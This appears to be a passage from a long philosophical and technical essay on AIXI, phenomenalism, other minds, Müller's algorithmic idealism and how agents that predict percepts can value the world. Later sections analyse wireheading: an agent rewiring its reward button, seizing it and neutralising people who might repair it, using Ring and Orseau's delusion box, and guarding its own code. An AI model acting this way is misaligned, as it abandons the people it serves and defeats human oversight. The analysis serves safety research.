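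That blank feed is still a percept. One of three anonymous AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's posts saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" forever with a fixed reward. The equivalence theorem supports this view if the fixed reward is zero. Bensinger's point about a special death symbol is also weaker here, because this agent has seen parts of its input go blank many times.

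Bensinger doubts that engineers could teach the same lesson with punishments. If they lower the reward whenever AIXI approaches a cliff, it may suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom. It may also notice that the punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and return to the cliff once everyone has left. This is a good objection to punishments that people administer, but it doesn't apply to the ten machines, because there the damage itself makes the feeds go blank.

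AIXI can never observe what follows the loss of the last machine, so it has to extrapolate from partial damage, and its prediction depends on which programs are short. The specialist replied that any learning agent, including a human, might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is a bad idea. That seems right, although humans evolved to feel pain and fear heights, which helps protect them. People who can't feel pain do injure themselves badly.

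### Choices that never go wrong

The part of Bensinger's argument about computation is harder to answer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a dualist, in the sense that it treats its policy as fixed and assumes nothing in the environment overwrites it. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also calls agents that stand outside their environment in this way "dualistic".

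The same specialist thought that AIXI could cope with much of this damage. Suppose that after step 718, choosing action $a_1$ has the effect of $a_2$. This is a different environment, and if the change is computable, AIXI already has programs that model it.

For example, suppose AIXI will choose between two buttons ten times, getting a reward of 1 for each right choice and nothing for each wrong one. Before it starts, it can accept a blow to the head that gives a reward of 3 but makes all its later choices random. If AIXI doesn't foresee the damage, it values the blow at 3 + 10 = 13, compared with 10 for refusing, so it accepts and gets 8 on average. But if it gives most weight to an environment that scrambles its button presses after a blow, it values the blow at 3 + 5 = 8 and refuses. It doesn't have to believe that its choices would change, and it could learn about the scrambling from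 a few milder blows.

This works less well if AIXI's record of its past contains the scrambled presses, because it then takes them for its own choices. It can learn from them how the game responds to presses, but not whether its own choices are carried out reliably. One repair is to have the agent work out from its past percepts what it would have pressed, and use those presses instead of the recorded ones. If the scrambling is computable, an AIXI with this repair provably does as well as an ordinary AIXI in a game that does the scrambling itself.

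AIXI's hypotheses still can't represent some changes to the agent. Suppose an accident alters AIXI's memory but leaves its reasoning intact. AIXI will then choose the action that would be best after a history that never happened. In general, no program can compute AIXI's choices, including this one, so no environment among its hypotheses is equivalent to the damage.

AIXI's formula also fails to account for improvements to the agent itself. Suppose a physical approximation of AIXI presses the right button 80 percent of the time, and a better chip would raise this to 95 percent. Over ten presses, the chip would produce 1.5 more correct presses on average. But if the machine plans with AIXI's formula, it assumes it will always press the right button, so it would pay nothing for the chip. Ideal AIXI doesn't need a better chip, so this problem affects only physical approximations.

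Both failures come from the assumption about the policy. An agent could drop that assumption and still predict percepts. Wyeth and Hutter discuss Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. They also discuss a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that lets an agent consider hypotheses that include agents as powerful as itself.

Their example, joint AIXI, uses Solomonoff's prior to predict its actions along with its percepts, so the same program can explain both. But in an environment where each percept merely repeats the preceding action, there are sequences of actions for which the joint prior never settles on the right prediction. It does learn the rule if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Together these results imply that the missing probability goes to the percepts ending, not to a wrong percept. If missing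 probability means death, joint AIXI would repeatedly assign a substantial probability to dying, even though its history never ends.

Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says they meant joint AIXI to illustrate the failures of this approach, not to solve them, and builds its own agent with reflective oracles instead. Treating the policy as part of the world is therefore not a simple correction, but that doesn't show that predicting percepts was the mistake.

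### Adding a sensor

In a discussion of Bensinger's posts, one participant suggested that a preprocessor could convert all of an agent's sensory data into one digital format, and asked why the agent would need a less rigid boundary between itself and its senses. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in reply how such an agent should remap its percepts when it gets a new sensor. He tentatively suggested an agent that could choose to treat any event in its computer's memory as an observation.

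The preprocessor works as long as the new data fit the old format. Consider a black-and-white camera with 100 by 100 pixels. If someone mounts it upside down, a program needs only a short extra instruction to turn the picture round. If someone rewires the pixels at random, specifying the new arrangement takes about

$$\log_2 (10{,}000!) \approx 118{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

which is as much information as twelve unpredictable pictures. That is expensive, but the loss bound still applies. A new thermometer is no harder if the designers left some spare bits in each percept. Those bits have always been 0, and now they start to vary. An agent that saw an engineer plug the thermometer in might even predict it.

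If there are no spare bits, adding the thermometer requires a larger set of possible percepts, and $\xi$ assigns no probabilities to the new ones. Someone has to define a new agent and decide how to rewrite the old history, including what the thermometer would have read before it was added. A hypothesis about the room could stay the same, with a new bridge rule for the thermometer. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce percepts in one fixed format, so in this case the difficulty does come from defining hypotheses by percepts.

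## Does the problem of other minds return?

Phenomenalists tend to rely on other perceivers. If a paralysed woman hallucinates grasping a doorknob that is really there, the phenomenalist can say that it is there partly because a visitor would feel it. Mill thought that possibilities of sensation seem more real than sensations because other people share those possibilities. Both answers assume that other people have experiences of their own, and critics have long doubted that a phenomenalist is entitled to assume this.

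### The charge of solipsism

Suppose a woman wants to know whether her friend has a toothache. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she must infer his body from her own sense-data, and then his pain from his body. Hume's premise, that people can know a causal connection only by experiencing both the cause and the effect, rules out both inferences. She therefore has to say that her friend's body is a pattern in her own experience and his toothache a more complicated pattern in it. But then the only mind that exists is hers. The encyclopedia treats this solipsism as absurd and calls it "a really decisive objection, if one were still needed".

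A. J. Ayer accepted more of this argument than most. In 1936 he held that people have to define one another in terms of what they could observe. On this account, the friend is conscious if he passes the tests that distinguish conscious people from dummies and machines. Ayer denied that this was solipsism, because he held that every person, himself included, was a construction out of experiences. In 1940 he argued instead that it is only a contingent fact that an experience belongs to one person's history and not to another's. On that view, the woman can make sense of a pain that isn't hers. By 1946 he doubted this argument and leaned back towards the behavioural account, though he found it too paradoxical to be confident in it.

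He had reason to hesitate. If we treat both selves as constructions, the woman is no more fundamental than her friend, but there is still no difference between her friend having a toothache and his behaving in every possible way as though he had one.

Bolender's version of phenomenalism avoids this, because his sensory Book contains the truths about everybody's experience. The friend's toothache is in the Book alongside the woman's own sensations, so nobody has to construct it from them. She still has to find out what the rest of the Book contains. She can't do that if she became a phenomenalist because of Hume's premise, which rules out inferences to any experience but her own. If she had other reasons, she can use Mill's argument from analogy. Mill saw that other people have bodies like his and act as he does when he has feelings, and he concluded that they have feelings too. The usual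 objection is that he generalised from a single case.

### People inside a program

Hume's premise doesn't hold for AIXI, because AIXI gives weight to mechanisms it can't observe, which can include a visitor's brain. In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, points out that human brains are computable, so AIXI can predict people as accurately as anyone can. Bensinger, the other speaker, agrees.

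For example, a visitor might answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, all correctly. A program that lists the answers needs 1,000 bits for them. If a program that works them out needs only 400, it gets $2^{600}$ times as much weight. These questions resemble Ayer's tests, but AIXI favours a mechanism that would produce the answers rather than defining the visitor's ability as a pattern of answers. Arithmetic alone is poor evidence for a person, since a pocket calculator also works out its answers. A visitor who gets tired, makes jokes and remembers last week's conversation is much harder to predict without computing something like a brain.

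The formula doesn't determine whether the computed brain feels anything. If feelings are certain kinds of computation, a detailed enough program already includes them. If they are something extra that makes no difference to behaviour, a program that adds them makes the same predictions as one that leaves them out. Using twenty extra bits to specify feelings would reduce a program's weight by a factor of about a million, but it would be silly to conclude that visitors probably feel nothing.

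### Agents as powerful as AIXI

Another AIXI is a harder case than a human visitor. No program computes AIXI's choices, so none of its hypotheses contains a second AIXI. AIXItl, a computable version, has the same problem. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle, but running them all takes about $t \times 2^l$ steps. With 20 bits and 1,000 steps, that is about a billion steps, a million times the limit for each hypothesis. The loss bound doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that some program in the sum generates the percepts.

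Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Kalai and Lehrer studied players in an endlessly repeated game who each play the best response to their beliefs. They proved in 1993 that if those beliefs give some probability (a grain of truth) to what the others actually do, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain much by changing strategy alone. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

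Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes that her opponent uses one of these strategies does best to cooperate until a defection seems likely enough, and then to defect, which is also a strategy in the class. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class no longer contains the best response.

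Their general solution gives every agent access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this machine output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The machine may consult the oracle too, which seems to invite a paradox. Consider a machine that asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer indicates. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The machine outputs 1 when the answer is no, so

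$$P(\text{output } 1) = 1 - q$$

If $q$ were below 1/2, this probability would be above 1/2, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so $q$ would be 1. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so $q$ would be 0. The only consistent value is therefore 1/2, which the definition permits because the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly $p$.

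With such an oracle, the class of computable environments includes the Bayesian mixture over that very class, and the agents can also compute their best actions. To choose between two actions, an agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action is worth more, and asks the oracle about it. An environment that contains other Bayesian agents of equal power is therefore among each agent's hypotheses. The oracle isn't computable, but a computer can approximate one with answers that eventually settle down, although nobody can tell when they have. (The oracle also reassigns the missing probability of programs that stall. These agents are therefore certain of another percept, and can't treat missing probability as the chance of death.)

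An agent can have the right hypothesis about another agent and still never learn to respond to it well. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who play matching pennies, where the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first plays heads, heads, tails over and over. The second always plays heads, so it wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win all of them by playing tails, tails, heads. But if its prior assigns a high probability to getting zero reward forever after playing tails, it never plays tails. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, which makes it explore enough to avoid this problem.

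In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They give a full proof for Bayesian players who know which game they are repeating. They also describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know in common. This is a large assumption in explaining how a solitary agent could come to believe in others. The agents can represent one another because they consult the same oracle, and the theorems don't cover agents whose oracles differ.

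### Can AIXI learn about itself from others?

Bensinger grants that AIXI can model brains, but he argues that it can't regard itself as similar to them. If he wanted to know what an unfamiliar hallucinogen would do to him, he could study its effects on other people, mice and simulated brains. He could use what he knows about how his own brain relates to his experiences to infer what the other people experience, and then predict what he would experience himself. He thinks of himself as "one mind among many". AIXI can't do this, he says, again because its formula fixes how it chooses. He adds that even if two AIXIs were physically identical, neither could directly infer anything about its own computations from the other's.

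A commenter on the post asked why the two agents couldn't recognise each other to some extent. Engineers could give each agent a camera, a mirror and a face that lights up in a smile whenever the agent gets a reward. Each would learn from the mirror that the smile goes with reward. When they met, each could tell when the other was being rewarded. This is Mill's argument from analogy, with a light in place of behaviour, and like Mill's it generalises from one case.

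A program that computes the room improves on the analogy. The 599-bit program from the discussion of bridge rules combines a world, an address for AIXI's camera and a decoder. If the room contains another camera of the same make, replacing the address and keeping the decoder gives that camera's percepts. The altered program is itself one of AIXI's hypotheses, although AIXI rejected it long ago because its output doesn't match AIXI's own percepts. Percepts are only symbols in an input register, so if the program describes the room correctly, there is nothing more to discover about the other camera's percepts, though this leaves open whether anybody feels anything.

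AIXI can also reason in the other direction, from others' cases to its own, at least for sensors. If it sees a solvent turn other cameras' pictures pink, it can expect the solvent to do the same to its own camera's picture, just as the agent with ten machines expected the last feed to go blank.

Bensinger's argument succeeds for a drug that affects judgement. AIXI may learn that the drug makes other agents choose badly, but its programs take its own actions as inputs, so no law in any program, however general, applies to its choices. At most, it can expect its button presses to be scrambled, as it did with the blow to the head. The obstacle is again the fixed policy, which an agent does not need in order to predict percepts.

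*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops agents of this kind. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. What the agent does is then evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, let two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent gives probability $s$ to the other player making the same choice as it does, whichever choice that is, its expected rewards are

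$$\text{cooperate: } 3s \qquad \text{defect: } s + 5(1-s) = 5 - 4s$$

It should cooperate if $s$ is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory is based only on the effects of the choice, and it recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Many philosophers would therefore reject this use of the evidence, but they could still accept that the agent has learned something about the other player from itself.

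### Are worlds with many observers simpler?

The paper also argues that Solomonoff's prior favours universes with similar agents, because a program can reuse the code for one agent to describe another. Its proof that an agent's policy and its environment always share some information under the prior supports this. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the world takes 300 bits and each of two unrelated policies takes 500, the whole program takes 1,300. If the second agent is instead a copy of the first, and the instruction to use the policy twice takes 20 bits, the program takes 820 and gets $2^{480}$ times as much weight.

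This does not refute solipsism. A world with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with dissimilar agents, but a world with only one of these agents takes fewer still, at 800 bits. Before any percepts arrive, the one-agent world has about a million times the weight of the world with two copies.

The better reply to the solipsist is that if the laws of the world produce agents, as evolution produced people, the program doesn't need a separate 500 bits for any of them. The same 300 bits may produce billions, and a program that produces only one needs extra instructions to prevent or delete the rest. A solipsistic program that computes no world at all would need some other way to account for everything other people seem to say and do. The shortest program for percepts like those people actually have may therefore compute a world with many observers. As with the sheet of paper,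 this is only a guess about program lengths.

### Starting with the observer

In *Law without law* (2019), the physicist Markus Müller starts much closer to solipsism, with observer states and no assumption of an external world. Each state is a finite string of bits that records an observer's memory and present observations, conscious or not. His one postulate is that a version of Solomonoff's prior gives the chance of each possible next state, so states that are easier to compress, given the present one, are more likely. These chances aren't anybody's beliefs, so an insect at the edge of a table may have a high chance of soon experiencing a fall even if it isn't intelligent enough to expect one.

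A phenomenalist who says that nothing makes the conditionals about experience true can now at least name a basic law that they follow. The law also has a surprising consequence. Müller proves that, in the long run, things will look to observers as if they lived in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. If each new state just adds one bit to the last, it is easy to see roughly why. As Wood and colleagues showed, $M$ is a weighted sum of semimeasures, and some of these are ordinary probabilistic laws $\nu_i$ with weights $w_i$. Let $A$ be the set of infinite histories on which the predictions of $M$ converge to those of $\nu_i$. Solomonoff's convergence theorem implies that $\nu_i(A) = 1$, so

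$$M(A) \ge w_i\, \nu_i(A) = w_i$$

If $M$ gives the real chances, an observer therefore has a probability of at least $w_i$ of ending up in a history where the chances converge to those given by the law $\nu_i$. This lower bound is about one in a thousand for a law with a weight of $2^{-10}$, but only about $10^{-30}$ for a law with a weight of $2^{-100}$, which makes it almost useless as a guarantee.

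The shortest way to compute such a law may be to compute a large world and read the observer's state from a small part of it. In his slides *Information-theoretic idealism* (2024), Müller imagines removing a frozen Earth from the universe and giving it to infinitely clever scientists. He thinks they could use the information in it to build surroundings that would make almost the same things happen to the Earth afterwards.

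But the theorem establishes less than the phrase "external world" suggests. $\nu_i$ gives probabilities only for an observer's states, and many programs compute it, perhaps including some that contain no room or table. Müller doesn't claim more than this, and in the August 2026 slides *Algorithmic idealism* explicitly leaves aside the question of what the world is really made of.

### Ann, Ben and the probabilistic zombie

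Müller assumes that every finite string of bits is the state of some conceivable observer, so he isn't a solipsist in the ordinary sense. His problem is whether these observers agree. Suppose Ann sees Ben. The laws of the world that emerges for Ann give a third-person probability for what Ben will record next. Ben's state gives a first-person probability for what he will experience next, but nothing in the postulate makes the two equal.

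Müller shows that predictions based on Ben's own history and predictions based on the laws of Ann's world usually become equal in the long run. If a 599-bit program computes Ann's world and picks out Ben in it, the loss bound implies that predictions based on Ben's history can lose at most about 599 bits more than predictions based on Ann's laws. A person's memory contains far more than 599 bits, so serious disagreements between the two should be rare by the time Ben is an adult.

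They can still occur. Suppose Ben lives in a computer simulation that has always followed simple laws, and Ann has arranged for his sky to turn green at noon. She is certain that she will see a simulated Ben staring at a green sky. But if specifying the exception takes 40 bits that nothing in Ben's state makes easier to find, his own chance of seeing a green sky is only about one in a trillion. Müller calls the Ben that Ann sees in such a case a "probabilistic zombie". Unlike the zombies of philosophy, he needn't lack experience. He is just very unlikely to be what the Ben she used to know experiences next. (Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, speaks of "probabilistic changelings", which seems a better name.)

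The old worry was that a friend who holds his jaw as if in pain might feel nothing. In Müller's theory, someone can instead worry that the person she sees no longer corresponds to the person she knew, and can estimate the chance of this in bits. This is real progress on agreement between observers, but the theory assumes from the start that other observers exist.

### Predictions that only one person can check

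*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), the latest version of the theory, opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him and simulate him after his death. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and there will be a computer later, and that no further fact exists. Müller thinks there is a further answer, a probability that depends on the structure of the patient's state and of the simulation. He also denies that the theory is really idealism, because although it starts with a self, it is not directly about consciousness and it predicts an external world.

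Nobody else could check whether the patient woke up, since the simulated man would say yes in either case. Müller trusts such private predictions because the same theory makes correct public ones. But a rival theory could make all the same public predictions and a different one about the patient, and the public evidence would support both theories equally. Müller can reply that his theory is the simplest extension of ordinary induction. That may be true, but he would then be relying on simplicity to choose between theories that no shared observation can distinguish, much as the realist did over the white card.

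Mueller's recent work with Caroline Jones raises a problem for anyone who wants to combine everybody's experiences into one account. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* argues that physical theories can't always give a single joint probability distribution for what all agents observe, a limit it calls Restriction A. One of its examples needs no quantum physics. In a closed laboratory, a process duplicates a woman called Freya. Somebody asks which side of the room she is on, and the copy that answers more slowly is destroyed. An outsider who doesn't know about the copying will assume there is one fact about what Freya saw, but there were two Freyas, who saw different things.

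Bolender's sensory Book could list what each Freya saw, but a quantum version of the problem is harder. Two observers in sealed laboratories each measure one of a pair of entangled particles, and two others outside can either ask them what they saw or perform a measurement on the entire laboratory. If the outside results follow the predictions of quantum theory, no joint distribution can describe what all four observed, provided that influences are local and the choices of measurement are independent of the particles. A phenomenalist who holds that one Book records what all four saw would have to give up one of these two assumptions. So would realists who think that every observation is an absolute fact. But a phenomenalist who builds the physical world out of everybody's experiences can't easily avoid this choice by saying that observations are relative to the observer, because she would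 then have no single Book from which to build the world.

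## Can an agent that predicts percepts value anything beyond them?

Even if AIXI's highest-weighted program computes a hospital and describes its patients correctly, what happens to them matters to AIXI only if it affects the reward. In AIXI's formula, $\xi$ supplies the probabilities and the sum $r_k + \dots + r_m$ supplies the goal, so someone could replace the goal without changing $\xi$. Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in *The Problem with AIXI*, relies on this when she calls reward learning and Solomonoff induction "two separate issues". A bad goal is therefore no objection to predicting percepts. It's less clear whether an agent whose hypotheses are programs that produce percepts can have a better goal.

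### Treating patients or rewiring the button

Suppose a nurse presses a button whenever a patient recovers, and the button sends AIXI a reward of 1. If AIXI treats patients as well as it can, it gets an average of 0.7 per step. It could instead spend ten steps rewiring the button, with no reward in the meantime, and then get 1 at every step. Over $m$ steps the totals are

$$\text{treat: } 0.7m \qquad \text{rewire: } m - 10$$

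Rewiring pays more once $m$ is above 33. Over 100 steps it brings in 90, compared with 70 for treating patients.

AIXI isn't mistaken about the world, and may predict quite accurately that the patients will go untreated. But its preferences concern only its own input, even if its beliefs concern a whole hospital. Bensinger calls this "preference solipsism". He expects a well-informed AIXI to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it. AIXI would have a reason to do so here, since a nurse who repaired the wiring would bring the reward back down to 0.7.

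AIXI can't prefer rewiring until it learns that rewiring works. Before then, punishments might keep it away from the wires, because it explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. But this protects the patients only as long as AIXI doesn't know that rewiring works.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask which goals lead to this behaviour. They imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of its environment. With each action, the agent also chooses a program for the box, which can change an observation before it reaches the agent. (Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*.) Ring and Orseau compare four agents that maximise different things. They argue for their results but do not always prove them in full.

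| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | reward in its input | sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeker | reaching a goal defined by its observations, soon | fakes the observations |
| Prediction-seeker | number of correct predictions | makes its input predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | number of hypotheses it rules out | doesn't use it consistently |

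The argument about the reinforcement learner is a short calculation. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, since no reward is above 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

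With an average reward of 0.7, it uses the box once it is about 77 percent sure that there is one.

The goal-seeker may need much less confidence, because the value of its goal halves with every step of delay. If it could really achieve the goal in ten steps but could fake the necessary observations in three, it will use the box as soon as $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. Unlike the reinforcement learner, which can change the reward and leave the rest of its input alone, the goal-seeker has to replace what it sees and so blinds itself.

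The prediction-seeker also blocks out real observations, because they might surprise it. Once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to produce something easy to predict instead. An agent whose goal is to predict well has a reason to make the world more predictable. This result doesn't apply to the Solomonoff inductor, which predicts well but has no goals.

The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from observations it wrote itself. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes it as an agent that explores its world without a teacher, halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Ring and Orseau's argument is about an ideal version that already knows the true environment when it plans, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

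The knowledge-seeker's goal also depends only on its history of actions and percepts, so an agent can have a goal of this kind without preferring to deceive itself. But the knowledge-seeker cares about the hospital only as a source of information. It would have no reason to prefer treating patients to burning the hospital down if it would learn more from the fire, and it would have no interest in a difference that could never show up in its percepts.

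Even the reinforcement learner can't ignore the world completely. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that gets no reward, they argue that the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. It can set its own reward to 1 forever as long as nobody interferes with it, so the outside world matters to it mainly as a source of threats.

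### Moving the goal inside the program

*Universal agents and utility functions* compares AIXI to someone watching bars on a screen who wants the bars to be high but doesn't connect them with anything in the environment. The paper replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function that assigns a value to each possible history. Such a function could give a high score to histories in which patients walk out of the hospital and a low score to any in which the agent touches the wires.

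In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen objects that this function still takes only the agent's observations and actions as input. Designers can penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent will exploit any form of tampering they miss.

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should be uncertain about the utility function. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, his value learner has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it from its history. Suppose a press of the nurse's button is normally evidence that she values what the agent has just done. If the agent has rewired the button, its history includes the rewiring, and a press is no longer evidence of what she values. So rewiring the button doesn't make the agent's actions any better by its own estimate. This seems an improvement, but the designers must correctly specify what counts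 as evidence, and the utility functions still score histories.

Mennen's own repair goes further. AIXI's formula averages over programs, and a program together with a sequence of actions fixes everything that happens in the world it computes. Mennen therefore replaces the rewards with a utility $U$ that looks at the program:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \; \sum_{q \,:\, q(a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} U(q, a_1 \dots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

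$U$ can now be the number of patients who recover in the program's hospital, and rewiring the button doesn't increase that number. Mennen concludes that there is "no danger of the agent wireheading", which means taking control of its own reward instead of doing what the reward was for.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a similar design in which the agent infers a model of its environment and then computes utility from that model. He points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this only works if the model is accurate. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. An accurate model also doesn't make the goal a good one. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates badly specified goals with the story of King Midas, who got the real gold he wished for but lost his food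 and his daughter when they turned to gold too.

Mennen's claim also assumes that $U$ stays the same. An agent that can edit its own utility function might replace $U$ with one that gives every outcome the highest score. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents by how they evaluate such a change. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it welcomes the replacement. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present function and foresees that it would stop treating patients after the change, because every outcome would score the same. If its present function gives treatment 70 and idleness 0, it keeps that function. Hibbard likewise argues that, under some usual assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions.

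A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue thought that anyone who defines utility over a sensory channel has "already lost". Such a function, the commenter wrote, is either wrong or has a second induction system hidden inside it. The second option deserves more credit than this. For any $U$, define the value of a complete history $h$, with actions $a$, as

$$V(h) = \sum_q w(q \mid h)\, U(q, a)$$

where $w(q \mid h)$ is the probability of program $q$ after that history. An agent that maximises the expected value of $V$ makes exactly the same choices as Mennen's agent, although $V$ assigns values only to histories. So a goal defined on histories can represent concern for patients. To write $V$ down, though, someone has to know the weight of each program, and $\xi$ doesn't determine those weights.

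### The sealed room

Suppose the agent can press a button that sends painkillers down a chute into a sealed room, and nothing ever comes back out. Only two programs fit the agent's history. One computes a person suffering in the room, whom the painkillers would relieve, and the other computes an empty room. The two programs are predictively equivalent, so the agent will get the same percepts whether or not anyone is there.

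The program with the person is 2 bits shorter, perhaps because its laws put someone in every such room and the other program needs an exception. It therefore has four times the weight, or a probability of 0.8. Pressing the button costs 1, and relieving the person would be worth 3. The expected value of pressing is

$$0.8 \times 3 - 1 = 1.4$$

so Mennen's agent presses. On another universal machine, the program with the empty room is 2 bits shorter. The person then has a probability of 0.2, and the expected value is

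$$0.2 \times 3 - 1 = -0.4$$

so the agent leaves the button alone.

Swapping the two lengths leaves their combined weight unchanged, so $\xi$ and the loss bound are the same on both machines, as is every prediction about percepts. AIXI would behave the same way on either machine, and it would never press if pressing reduced its reward. The probability of a white card also varied with the machine, but in that case nothing depended on it. Here, the choice of machine doesn't make prediction worse, but it determines whether a person who may be in pain gets any help.

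An agent that cared only about percepts could leave open the question of who is in the room. If $U$ depends on the answer, the agent has to act on some probability, and no percept can correct its choice of that probability.

Larger stakes make this worse. Suppose a program with $10^{100}$ people in the room takes 50 more bits than a program with one person. The extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of only about $10^{15}$, so if $U$ adds up everyone's relief, this far-fetched program dominates the calculation, and a program with still more people dominates that one. Mennen notes that the sum may not converge if $U$ is unbounded and therefore assumes a bounded $U$. AIXI doesn't have this problem as long as its reward channel has a fixed range. A designer who gives an agent concern for other people has to decide how much any number of them can matter, and can't derive that from prediction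 either.

### A longer corridor

The program in the example contained something that everyone would recognise as a person, but agents that learn may come to describe the world in terms that their designers never considered. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear at all. It now has a better theory but can't apply its goal to it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and things in a model.

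He observes that AIXI avoids such crises because its goal is about percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever the agent believes. He still finds this approach unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

De Blanc's own method looks for a translation between the old model and the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, a table of probabilities for how each action changes the state, and another for what the agent perceives in each state. The method searches for a map from new states to old ones, and another back, such that translating a state, predicting in the other model and translating the result back gives nearly the same answer as predicting directly. It calculates the errors as Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates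 another. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that there are five places. His program matched the new ends with the old ends, and the new middle place about equally with the two old places in between. The first row of the table gives the resulting values for his agent's goal. The second row gives the values that the same matching produces for a different goal, standing in the third of the four places.

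| Original goal | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third place | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is clearly right, but the test was easy. Only the right-hand end looks like a right-hand end, so a goal defined by percepts would have worked just as well after the discovery. In the second row, the agent prefers the fourth place to the third. "Third from the left" and "next to the right-hand end" were the same place in the old corridor, but they are different places in the new one. The map in effect uses the second description, and the original goal doesn't determine whether that's correct.

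De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. That's reasonable, since names don't affect what a model predicts, but it leaves some goals undetermined. Programs 3 and 4 in the card example, stripped of everything else, had the same structure with "card" and "lamp" swapped. A map that sends the card to the card fits no better than one that sends it to the lamp, so an agent that wanted a white card might end up wanting a white lamp.

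He calls his method ad hoc. It doesn't work for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors never change. He adds that people go through ontological crises and that it would be useful to know how they resolve them. People kept caring about warm rooms after they learned quantum physics, which suggests that the problem isn't hopeless, but they didn't have to write down their values in terms of atoms beforehand.

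### Finding a person in a program

Mennen greatly understates the difficulty of defining $U$ in writing that all it has to do is compute everything that happens in a program and decide how desirable it is. A program that computes the hospital needn't store a patient in one place or label her as a patient. It might track her atoms, a wave function, or some compressed quantity from which one could recover her only after a long calculation. Hibbard accepts that designers must state the utility function as specifications for the agent to match with structures in its learned model. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue asked how anyone could write a function that gives a sensible value to the state of an arbitrary Turing machine.

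The main obstacle is that the designers have to say what would count as a patient in a program nobody has ever seen. The lack of computing power is a lesser obstacle, since AIXI and Mennen's agent are uncomputable anyway. Some proposals define value directly over the computations a world carries out, but someone still has to say which computations are valuable.

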